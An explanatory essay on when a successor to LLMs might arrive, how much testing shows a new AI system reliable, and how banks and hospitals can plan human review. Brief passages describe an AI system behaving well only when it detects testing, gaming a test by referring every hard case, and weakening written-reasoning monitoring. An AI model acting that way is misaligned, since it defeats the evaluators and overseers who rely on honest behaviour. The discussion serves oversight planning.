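Even for a single design, forecasters can choose different starting dates. Before the transformer, many language systems used a network called long short-term memory (LSTM), introduced in 1997. A forecaster in 2016 who counted from 1997 would have given a successor a 1 in 20 chance of appearing within a year. One who counted from 2014, when LSTMs became prominent in machine translation, would have said 1 in 3. The transformer appeared in 2017, which fits the second forecast better, but one case can't show which way of counting is right in general.

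Most of the long tail in Lindy's law comes from not knowing the yearly chance of a successor. If researchers knew that this chance was constant, and that a successor had a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, as under Lindy's law, the chance within three years would be about 21%, close to Lindy's 25%. But the chance of waiting more than 81 years would be only 0.2%, compared with Lindy's 10%. Better evidence about the yearly chance could therefore shrink the tail a great deal. The three-year figure is much less sensitive to this uncertainty.

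The rule may not fit inventions at all. It assumes that today is an ordinary moment in the paradigm's life, but people ask about a paradigm's lifespan when it has just become very successful or has started to disappoint them. It also leaves out everything else people know, such as how much money investors have put into alternatives and how well JEPAs do in tests.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied similar reasoning to the Berlin Wall when he visited it in 1969. The wall was eight years old, and he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between about 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott published the story in 1993, and people rarely publish such predictions when they fail. A proper test would take many technologies at dates chosen at random and count how many were displaced before they were a third older. If Lindy's law holds, about a quarter should have been.

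Without such a test, the odds are most useful for checking confident claims. Anyone who is 90% sure that a successor will arrive by 2029, or that none will arrive by 2050, needs strong evidence about a particular design.

### Would a new paradigm continue the trend?

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm might not noticeably change the pace of progress. In the past, he writes, new paradigms let researchers keep getting better results from more computing power after an old method stopped improving. He thinks leading companies have little reason to take a risk on alternatives while larger LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stopped improving, the companies would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress would resume from where it had stopped. He therefore advises forecasting AI by extending the current trend.

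Computer hardware is a good precedent for a breakthrough that keeps progress going. Carlini notes that nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but transistors removed that limit and computers kept improving. His example of progress that stalled is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four, and astronauts reached the moon in 1969. The share then fell by half within five years. The last moonwalk was in 1972, more than fifty years before Carlini wrote.

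Popper would have called Alexander's pattern a trend rather than a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trend, unlike a law, can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Progress in AI has depended on rapidly growing spending. According to Carlini, the most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. If the money ran short just as LLMs stopped improving, companies might not be able to afford many experiments with possible replacements.

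Alexander's claim about companies is also a reason to doubt that a replacement will come early. If they look seriously for a new paradigm only when LLMs stall, every improvement in LLMs postpones the search. He probably overstates this, since investors put about a billion dollars into each of AMI and World Labs while LLMs were still improving. But that is little compared with what the leading companies spend on LLMs.

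An invention can also take years to become a useful product. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time building larger models, and that a company could now give a promising new design enough computing power almost immediately. That is plausible for a design that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data as current models. But developers of a system that has to learn from robots or medical outcomes might need to wait for the data, however many chips they owned.

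### A successor need not be more reliable

All these odds are for a change as revolutionary as the transformer, and Alexander is interested in whether such a change could lead to AGI. A hospital that wants to do less checking needs a system that makes fewer prescription mistakes, and these odds don't measure the chance of getting one.

The landmarks on his list had mixed effects on reliability. Writing out their reasoning helped models catch some of their own mistakes. Training on human ratings made chatbots far more useful, but GPT-4 lost some of its calibration in post-training. The transformer was adopted because it translated better and trained faster than its rivals, but models built on it also produced false statements more fluently than any earlier design.

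If there is a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance that it would be much more reliable at the hospital's work, the hospital has a 12.5% chance of getting a much more reliable successor in that time. The 50% is only an illustration, because Lindy's law can't be used to estimate it.

### More researchers and AI that does research

Alexander thinks progress will be faster than Lindy's law implies, mainly because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast. Suppose research effort doubles every three years, and the chance of a breakthrough depends on the amount of work done rather than the time elapsed. If researchers did 1 unit of work in the transformer's first three years, they did 2 in the next three and 4 in the three after that, for a total of 7. They will do 8 in the coming three years. The chance of a successor in that time is then 8/(7 + 8), or 53%, instead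 of the 25% implied by Lindy's law. Over the coming nine years, the chance is 89% instead of 50%.

Discoveries may also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander thinks growth in a field usually offsets this, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. He calls Lindy's law an upper bound on the wait because he expects AI to advance faster than that. But "upper bound" is too strong, since the extra researchers help only if they look for new paradigms, and many work on improving LLMs.

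AI systems that do research could add far more research effort than new graduates could. Jeannot (2026) notes in *The Industrialization of Research* that these systems can explore many hypotheses at once, far faster than a human team, and can draw on every discipline. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours to solve a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on. But Knuth had chosen the problem, and a new paradigm may depend on someone noticing that the field is working on the wrong problem.

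Jeannot doubts that current systems can make that kind of leap. He considers LLMs "stochastic interpolation machines" that recombine what they have learned, whereas Einstein had to abandon accepted ideas about space and time. He proposes giving an AI system all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. Success would be impressive, but a failure might only mean that the model was too weak, because so little text from before 1905 survives to train it on.

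Events have weakened the general claim that LLMs can't produce new knowledge. In March 2025, Carlini wrote that producing new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier he could think of that LLMs might never cross. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem 14 months later. The problem already existed, though, so Jeannot can still say that no LLM has replaced the framework in which people ask such questions.

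But the next AI paradigm may not require a leap like Einstein's. The transformer was largely a recombination of known ideas. Researchers had been using attention in machine translation since 2014, attached to networks that read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention, dropped the word-by-word reading and added other familiar parts. A system that is good at recombination might therefore find the transformer's successor. People who think LLMs can't invent what replaces them have to show that the next step is different in kind from the last one, and Popper's argument makes that hard, because nobody can yet describe the next step.

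Jeannot also suggests how AI could slow the search. Systems that work well within existing frameworks could produce many small results, while researchers who question those frameworks struggle to get attention and money. Breakthroughs would then become rarer even as the number of papers grew. AI could plausibly shorten the wait for a breakthrough by a lot or lengthen it somewhat. A shorter wait looks more likely because LLMs have already solved hard problems.

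### Forecasting which ideas will combine

Some researchers try to predict discoveries from the scientific literature. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) treats a field as a network of concepts, such as "quantum algorithm" or "computer architecture". Two concepts are linked in a given year if enough papers deal with both. For quantum computing, the minimum rose from two papers in the early 1990s to seven in 2023. A program learns from past networks to predict which links will exist one to five years later and how many papers will contain each pair.

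One of its most useful clues is the Adamic–Adar index, which measures how many neighbours two concepts share and gives more weight to rare ones:

AA = sum of 1/log(number of links) over all shared neighbours

With natural logarithms, a shared neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43 to the total, while one with 1,000 links adds only 0.14. Two concepts that both connect to the same obscure topic are therefore rated more likely to become linked than two that both connect to "computer science".

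In quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants, the program ranked a pair that became linked above one that did not at least 95% of the time. If links are rare, a program that ranks pairs this well can still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs will become linked, and the program flags 85 of them along with 10% of the rest. It then flags 1,075 pairs, of which only about 8% become linked. Over longer periods, the strongest clue was whether the two concepts already had a link, so part of the program's success comes from predicting that existing links will last.

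Maillart and colleagues say their method forecasts precursors of breakthroughs, and that they have not yet tested whether the links it predicts lead to unusually important work. Its forecasts of a link's future strength were also worse over three years or more in the fastest-growing fields, which is a bad sign for forecasting AI.

A research funder could use the method to learn that more papers are likely to combine, say, world models with formal verification, but a hospital couldn't use it to learn when such a combination would work. The method also can't forecast a concept that isn't in the network yet. In 2016 "transformer" was not a concept in AI, and its inventors' boldest step was to remove a component, which adds no link for a program to predict.

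## What it takes to show that a new system is reliable

Showing that a new system is reliable can take many years after the breakthrough behind it. Google was testing self-driving cars by 2009, and 14 years later Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023). By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles, according to Waymo's safety data, which is enough to show that they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers but too few to compare death rates. Evidence that a successor to LLMs is reliable could build up much faster in some office work, but hardly any faster in medicine, where a mistake may take months to come to light.

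### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a new system gets no more than 1 prescription in 10,000 wrong. It tries the system on *n* prescriptions and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

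(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 clean trials.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects not seen in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of 1,500 patients had a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as 1 patient in 500, though the true rate may be far lower.

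A system that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has only a 5% chance of passing the test by completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. A system that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. The hospital could allow one mistake, but it would then need about 47,000 trials.

The pharmacists who mark the trials may also miss mistakes. If they catch only 90% of them, the hospital needs about 33,000 trials instead of 30,000. The hospital must also decide beforehand what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts it as reliable behaviour when a system that can't support its answer passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but a system could then pass the test by referring every difficult prescription to a pharmacist, so the hospital should count referrals too.

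### Why clean trials can mislead

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the hospital makes its 30,000 trials by rewording 1,000 patients' records 30 times each, it may never test a rare combination of drugs that confuses the system. In the worst case, it has run only 1,000 useful trials, too few to support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000.

Using a second AI system as a checker raises a similar problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Two agents that each fail 1 time in 100 would both fail on the same case 1 time in 10,000 only if their failures were independent.

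Failures that come in clusters can also make a system seem to improve. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and once the researchers allowed for this extra variation, they couldn't distinguish the fall from no change.

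Updates cause another difficulty because, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. A hospital that writes 200 prescriptions a day would take 150 days to reach 30,000. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months of GPT-6 Astra. If the hospital restarted its count for releases that frequent, it would never finish. It could keep the old version but would miss the improvements. For a system that keeps learning in use, Pan and colleagues would treat each retained change as a new version that needs testing.

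Trials without failures are the weakest evidence of reliability when a system can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. If an AI system learned to behave well only during tests, a possibility METR has raised, running 30 million trials instead of 30,000 would not expose it. Checking a random sample of the system's ordinary work helps, provided the system can't distinguish the sampled cases from the rest.

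### What self-driving cars had to show

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The first row of the table applies the rule of three.

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
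|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million |

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years of testing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show by test driving alone that their cars were safe before release.

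They were right about that, but the fleets grew far beyond 100 cars. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo's total passed 220 million by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and grew by about 50 million in the next three months. At 4 million miles a week, the rate Waymo reported when its total stood at 170 million, a fleet would cover RAND's 275 million in about 16 months.

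*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported Waymo's latest figures in September. They work out to about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death over 271 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. For crashes with any injury, Waymo had about 180 and human drivers about 1,020. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it publishes the data behind them. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was an exception, as the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates.

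Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

The comparison has other limits. It leaves out motorways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. It combines many versions of the software, so it doesn't show how safe the current one is. The cars can also get help from a person at a remote centre in unusual situations, so the record is of a system with some human support.

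Waymo removed the drivers long before it had this evidence. It relied on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company assesses each new version this way before release and then uses crash data to check whether its assessments were right. An organisation adopting a new kind of AI would also have to start using it before the strongest evidence existed.

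### How much evidence carries over to a new design

Engineers rarely begin testing a system with no evidence about it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much good evidence about a car's design could reduce the road testing needed.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road test, that a car's death rate is a hundred times lower than a human driver's. They might have this confidence because a simple, verified backup system can bring the car to a safe stop. To be cautious, assume that if they are wrong, the car is only just worse than a human driver, since that is hard to detect. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply them by 19/9. Each mile without a death multiplies them by about 1 + 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, where the small number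 is the difference between the two death rates per mile. The distance needed is therefore

ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

Now suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces its software. How far the new version must drive depends on how confident the engineers are that it is no worse than the old one:

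| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is far higher than the 69 million miles needed for the old version because the engineers started with strong evidence about the old design, while the calculation for the new one assumes only that it is probably no worse. If they had equally strong evidence about the new design, they could start again and need 69 million miles.

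Even a change of season can make evidence lose most of its value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged car that had driven through winter and would now drive in summer. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free driving situations in winter could replace only about 120 in summer, and more winter evidence helped less and less.

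Replacing LLMs with a successor would be a much larger change than installing new software in the same car. The successor's developers would find it hard to claim 99% confidence that it was no worse than LLMs at a hospital's work, so hospitals' years of using LLMs would be weak evidence about its reliability.

Existing tests would still be useful for a new system. A hospital that had collected 30,000 past prescriptions and agreed on the right answers could run the system on all of them in a day. It would have to keep the answers private so that a developer couldn't train the system on them.

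### Ways to shorten the process

Formal proof can replace trials for requirements that people can state exactly, such as a maximum dose. For other requirements, engineers can test parts of the system separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a car in which one part plans the driving, a second approves or rejects each plan, and a third takes over with a low-risk manoeuvre if necessary.

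Suppose an AI system gets 1 prescription in 100 wrong, and a checker misses 1 wrong prescription in 100. If the checker is as good at spotting this system's mistakes as others, 1 prescription in 10,000 gets through with an error. By the rule of three, a hospital could test the checker on just 300 wrong prescriptions. But the system would have to write about 30,000 prescriptions to produce that many errors, so waiting for them would take as long as testing the system and checker together. The hospital can plant 300 errors instead, as long as they are as hard to spot as the real ones.

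Focusing on difficult cases can save as much testing. If all of a system's failures involve the 1% of patients with severe kidney disease, then 300 failure-free trials on those patients are as informative as 30,000 on patients in general. But these trials would miss any failures on patients whom nobody thought to include. Pan and colleagues recommend testing AI agents with faulty tools, corrupted memory and misleading documents, which may be rare in ordinary use.

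Better records make each trial more informative. Salako and Muhammad give an example of a checker that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only that there were four failures, an assessor can't tell how many of them were missed dangers. They found that even assessors who try to interpret such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Interventions also leave gaps in the record. When a car brakes, nobody sees whether it would otherwise have crashed, and when a pharmacist changes a prescription, nobody sees whether the original would have harmed the patient.

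Staged release lets an organisation gather evidence while limiting the damage. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits the risk from a self-driving car at first and relies on the car more as its record of safe driving grows. Pan and colleagues recommend starting AI systems on tasks where a person confirms the result, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. For example, after 30,000 trials without a mistake, a hospital could let a system handle the next 10,000 similar prescriptions alone and expect no more than about one mistake, if conditions stay the same.

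### How quickly trusted use could follow

Alexander argues that a company could give a promising new design enough computing power almost immediately. It could also deploy the finished model quickly, because the data centres already exist and it can copy the model to all of them. A thousand copies could work through 30,000 test prescriptions in minutes. Once a system is in use, evidence can grow quickly too. Waymo's driverless miles rose from 1 million to 271.3 million in less than three and a half years, doubling about every five months.

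Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Rabanser on measuring reliability, expect adoption to be slow in high-stakes work. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They argue that adoption moves as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Safety concerns slow it further, because testers can't easily foresee all the conditions a complex model will meet.

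Computing power helps most when a program can check the results, as in mathematics and much of coding. People could come to trust a new system there within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case in medicine, because a hospital that needs to know whether patients come to harm within a year of treatment has to wait a year. Self-driving cars were easier to test in this respect, because a crash is usually obvious at once.

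Waiting can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that found releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Likewise, if a new system made fewer mistakes than a hospital's current arrangements, every month of delay would harm some patients. But this argument holds only if the system is safer, which the hospital can't yet know.

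Suppose a successor to LLMs went on sale in January 2029, ready for medical use. If a hospital wrote 200 prescriptions a day with it, had pharmacists check them all and followed each patient for a year, the hospital would have its 30,000 results in mid-2030. By then the developer would probably have replaced the version the hospital had tested.

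## Planning human oversight without knowing what comes next

A hospital or bank can decide how much checking to pay for this year without knowing when a successor to LLMs will arrive. It needs to know how often its current system fails, how much harm a failure does and how many failures its reviewers catch. Forecasts matter more for commitments that take years to produce benefits, and for laws, which may still apply long after people have stopped using LLMs.

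### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war, such as one over Taiwan, if it is plausible, would do great damage and would be hard to respond to, even when people disagree about its probability. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* takes a similar approach, and departments have widely used an earlier set of the Office's scenarios.

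A probability also leaves out much of what a decision depends on. People can know that an event has a 20% chance of happening without knowing whether a particular action would change that chance. A government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

Many people argue that preparing too early is a safer mistake than preparing too late. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, those who prepared in the 2020s have mainly spent money early on expertise and testing that are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this view. Large companies can afford to comply with badly designed rules more easily than start-ups can. Such rules also discourage some research, though nobody can count the inventions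 that people never pursued. And people can cite the possibility of a catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

RAND favours measures that help in many futures, such as training people to evaluate AI systems and tracking what the systems can do. These stay useful if the paradigm changes because they don't depend on one design. Other measures make sense only if AGI comes early, such as strict near-term safety rules, or only if it comes late. RAND wants decision-makers to state such assumptions openly and to set triggers, meaning observable results that would lead them to revise a plan.

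One of RAND's suggested triggers is an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own. In November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, and at METR's latest doubling rate they would reach two-week tasks around March 2027. It could be argued that AI already passed this trigger by translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a researcher gave the agents occasional instructions, so they may not count as having worked on their own.

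Sarma and colleagues expect disputes like this, and warn against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and become too good for benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. A bank has an easier task than a government, because it can measure how often a system fails at the bank's own work.

### When review pays for itself

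Suppose a bank uses an AI system to process loan applications, and a person reviews each case for $12. A failure that nobody catches costs $50,000 on average, and reviewers catch 60% of failures. If the system fails on a share *p* of cases, reviewing a case saves an average of *p* × 0.6 × $50,000, or $30,000 × *p*. Review pays for itself when

30,000 × *p* > 12, which means *p* > 1/2,500

Reviewing 10,000 cases costs $120,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the reviewers catch six of the ten failures and save $300,000. At 1 in 10,000, they catch 0.6 failures on average and save $30,000, so the bank would do better without them.

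This calculation doesn't depend on the system's design or on any forecast. If an LLM and a JEPA each fail once in 1,000 cases, both need review, even if every expert expects a better system next year. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 7,500 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below the threshold.

The bank may not know whether its system has improved enough. Suppose it handles 100,000 cases a year, and the failure rate is either still 1 in 1,000 or has fallen to 1 in 10,000. Another year of review wastes $900,000 if the rate has fallen, while stopping review loses $1.8 million if it hasn't. The bank should therefore keep reviewing unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the system has improved.

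### Four possible futures

The table uses the same figures to compare what each plan costs over ten years, in millions of dollars, counting both review and uncaught failures. Assume the bank's system starts with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a reliable system has a rate of 1 in 10,000. In the first column of results, LLMs become reliable after four years. In the second, a reliable successor replaces them after two years. In the third, nothing reliable appears within ten years. In the last, a successor arrives after two years and is more capable but fails just as often as LLMs.

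| Plan | LLMs become reliable | Reliable successor soon | Late or never | More capable, no more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never review | 23.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Always review | 21.2 | 17.6 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Stop after two years because of a forecast | 19.4 | 10.4 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Stop after a year of evidence that the system is reliable | 16.7 | 11.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 |

Waiting for a year of evidence is the cheapest plan, or ties for cheapest, in every scenario except the one where a reliable successor arrives soon. In that case, waiting costs $0.9 million more than trusting the forecast, because the bank pays for a year of review that turns out to be unnecessary. If no reliable system arrives, trusting the forecast costs $14.4 million more than waiting. If those were the only two possibilities, the bank would have to be more than 94% sure of a reliable successor within two years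 for trusting the forecast to cost less on average.

A bank that measures its LLM's failures would notice if an ordinary update made the model reliable. If it waited for news of a breakthrough instead, it might spend years paying for unnecessary review.

A more capable successor that fails as often as an LLM could be the most dangerous of the four, because managers may trust it with larger loans. If the average failure then costs $200,000, the threshold for stopping review falls to 1 in 10,000, and the bank would need to keep reviewing at failure rates that were low enough to stop when the loans were smaller.

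Forecasts start to matter when the bank has to commit money for years. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, review saves $1.8 million a year after the reviewers' pay, so software for reviewers that costs $2.7 million pays for itself in 18 months. The Lindy odds of a successor to the transformer in that time are about 14%. A $15 million review centre would take more than eight years to pay for itself, and the odds of a successor by then are nearly 50%. A successor might not be reliable enough to make the centre unnecessary, but improved LLMs could also make it unnecessary. The bank would be wiser to rent the building and hire people who can also do other work.

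### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats every harm as a sum of money, but a hospital can't reverse a death the way a bank can refund a customer. The average also doesn't show how failures are spread over time. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a bank with 100,000 cases a year might have ten separate failures each year, or 200 on a single day every 20 years, which could bankrupt it. For harms like these, an organisation needs limits that apply before the system acts, such as a cap on the size of a payment or a day's delay before it goes out.

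Another weakness is the assumption that reviewers always catch 60% of failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,500, someone who reviews 100 cases a day encounters a failure about once every five weeks. Staying alert for something so rare is hard, and people tend to trust a machine that is nearly always right, a habit known as automation bias. Speakers in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, add that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't clear how a model reached its result.

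If the reviewers' catch rate fell to 20%, the threshold would rise to 1 in 833. By this calculation, the bank would stop reviewing a system that fails once in 1,000 cases, even though the system was no safer than before. The bank should try to improve the review first. It could plant known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, or ask reviewers for their own decision before showing them the system's.

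Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they do so in 1 case in 1,000 and each reversal costs $2,000, review costs $14 a case instead of $12, and the threshold moves to about 1 in 2,100.

Some oversight has a purpose other than accuracy. Someone who is refused a loan may want an explanation from a person who can change the decision. That need would remain even if the system failed only once in a million cases. The bank could stop routine review and still pay people to hear appeals. If 1% of applicants appealed and each appeal cost $100 to hear, this would add only $1 to the average cost of a case. Belle suggests a rule of thumb that suits less reliable systems, which is to use generative AI where high reliability isn't critical, people can oversee it and recombining existing patterns is enough.

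### Triggers for changing the amount of review

The bank could write its triggers down before it has any reason to want a particular answer:

| What the bank observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| A failure rate below 1 in 2,500, with 95% confidence | Considers reviewing a sample instead of every case |
| A new version or a new design from the supplier | Returns to full review until the system passes the bank's tests |
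| Reviewers catching fewer than half of the planted errors | Changes how they work before changing how much they review |
| A large rise in the average cost of a failure | Recalculates the threshold |
| A new design that beats the present system on the bank's private tests | Starts a supervised trial |

RAND's warning about automatic trip wires applies mainly to triggers that relax review. Restoring full review by mistake costs the bank $12 a case, so that can happen automatically. Relaxing it by mistake could cost far more, so someone who knows what else has changed should decide how to act on the result.

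The bank can review a sample of its cases to learn when to restore full review. Reviewing 10% of them would cost $120,000 a year instead of $1.2 million. Reviewers would find about six failures a year if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, and usually one or none if it were 1 in 10,000. They would therefore notice a serious rise in the failure rate within months, but a sudden disaster could do its damage before then.

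### Which oversight carries over to a new design

Authority to stop a system carries over to any successor because it depends on the organisation. Someone must have the right to switch the system off, and their manager must accept the lost work. The mechanism for stopping it may need rebuilding, though. A bank can stop an LLM between processing one application and the next without much trouble, but a robot that is lifting a patient has to put the patient down first. If the bank's system keeps learning in use, the bank may also need a saved earlier version to return to.

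Logs will still be useful if another technology replaces LLMs, provided they record each system's inputs, outputs and version, and what happened afterwards. A bank that keeps such records will be able to compare a successor with its LLM on the same cases. Outside testing will also still be useful, although the testers will need new tests for failures that LLMs don't have. Liability will still apply too, since a customer who has lost money can claim compensation whatever design caused the loss.

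Reading a model's written reasoning depends much more on the model being an LLM. When an agent writes down that it plans to delete another team's file, a person or a second model can stop it. V-JEPA 2 plans with lists of numbers, so it leaves no written plan to read. Modifying an LLM can also weaken this check, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, which needed fewer written steps than its predecessor. An organisation that relies on reading the reasoning should therefore have another check ready before it changes systems.

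OpenAI proposed a safety measure in November that has a similar limitation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants AI companies to compare their models by perplexity and use the results in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements even though they help its competitors.

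Perplexity has an advantage over the amount of computing power that went into a model as a measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. But a standard JEPA doesn't assign probabilities to words, so it has no perplexity. A law that restricted only models with very low perplexity would therefore not cover a powerful JEPA.

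### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the text reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*.

The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt the system. The text on activemind.legal requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", which applies to a robot holding a patient as well as to an LLM.

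Article 14 of the EU AI Act should still apply if another kind of system replaces LLMs. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions (Springlex, *Article 14 Human oversight*). LLMs, JEPAs and neurosymbolic systems can all fit that definition. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), neighbouring articles cover risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Any design would also need these.

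The technical standards that detail these duties could become outdated much faster. According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), in May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request. At that pace, if a new design needed its own standards and the Commission asked for them in January 2029, the first might not appear until mid-2032.

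On 29 May 2026, the EU adopted an amendment postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. A European bank therefore has about a year before Article 14 applies to its lending system, but waiting would lose it money if its failure rate is already above the threshold.

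Article 14 also can't make reviewers pay attention. It requires developers to make oversight possible and includes a warning to reviewers about automation bias, but a reviewer who knows about the bias can still approve 2,000 cases without reading them properly.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants American law to regulate the development of the most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work within each company with roughly the same access as employees.

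The two remaining principles would control the speed of progress. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. The government would also block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the company also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

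None of the five principles mentions LLMs, but some depend on measurements that might:

| Rule | Would it survive a new paradigm? | What people might have to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Yes | Technical standards and tools for interpreting output |
| Risk assessments and incident reports | Yes | The list of risks |
| Government or licensed testing | Yes | The tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | The evaluators' expertise |
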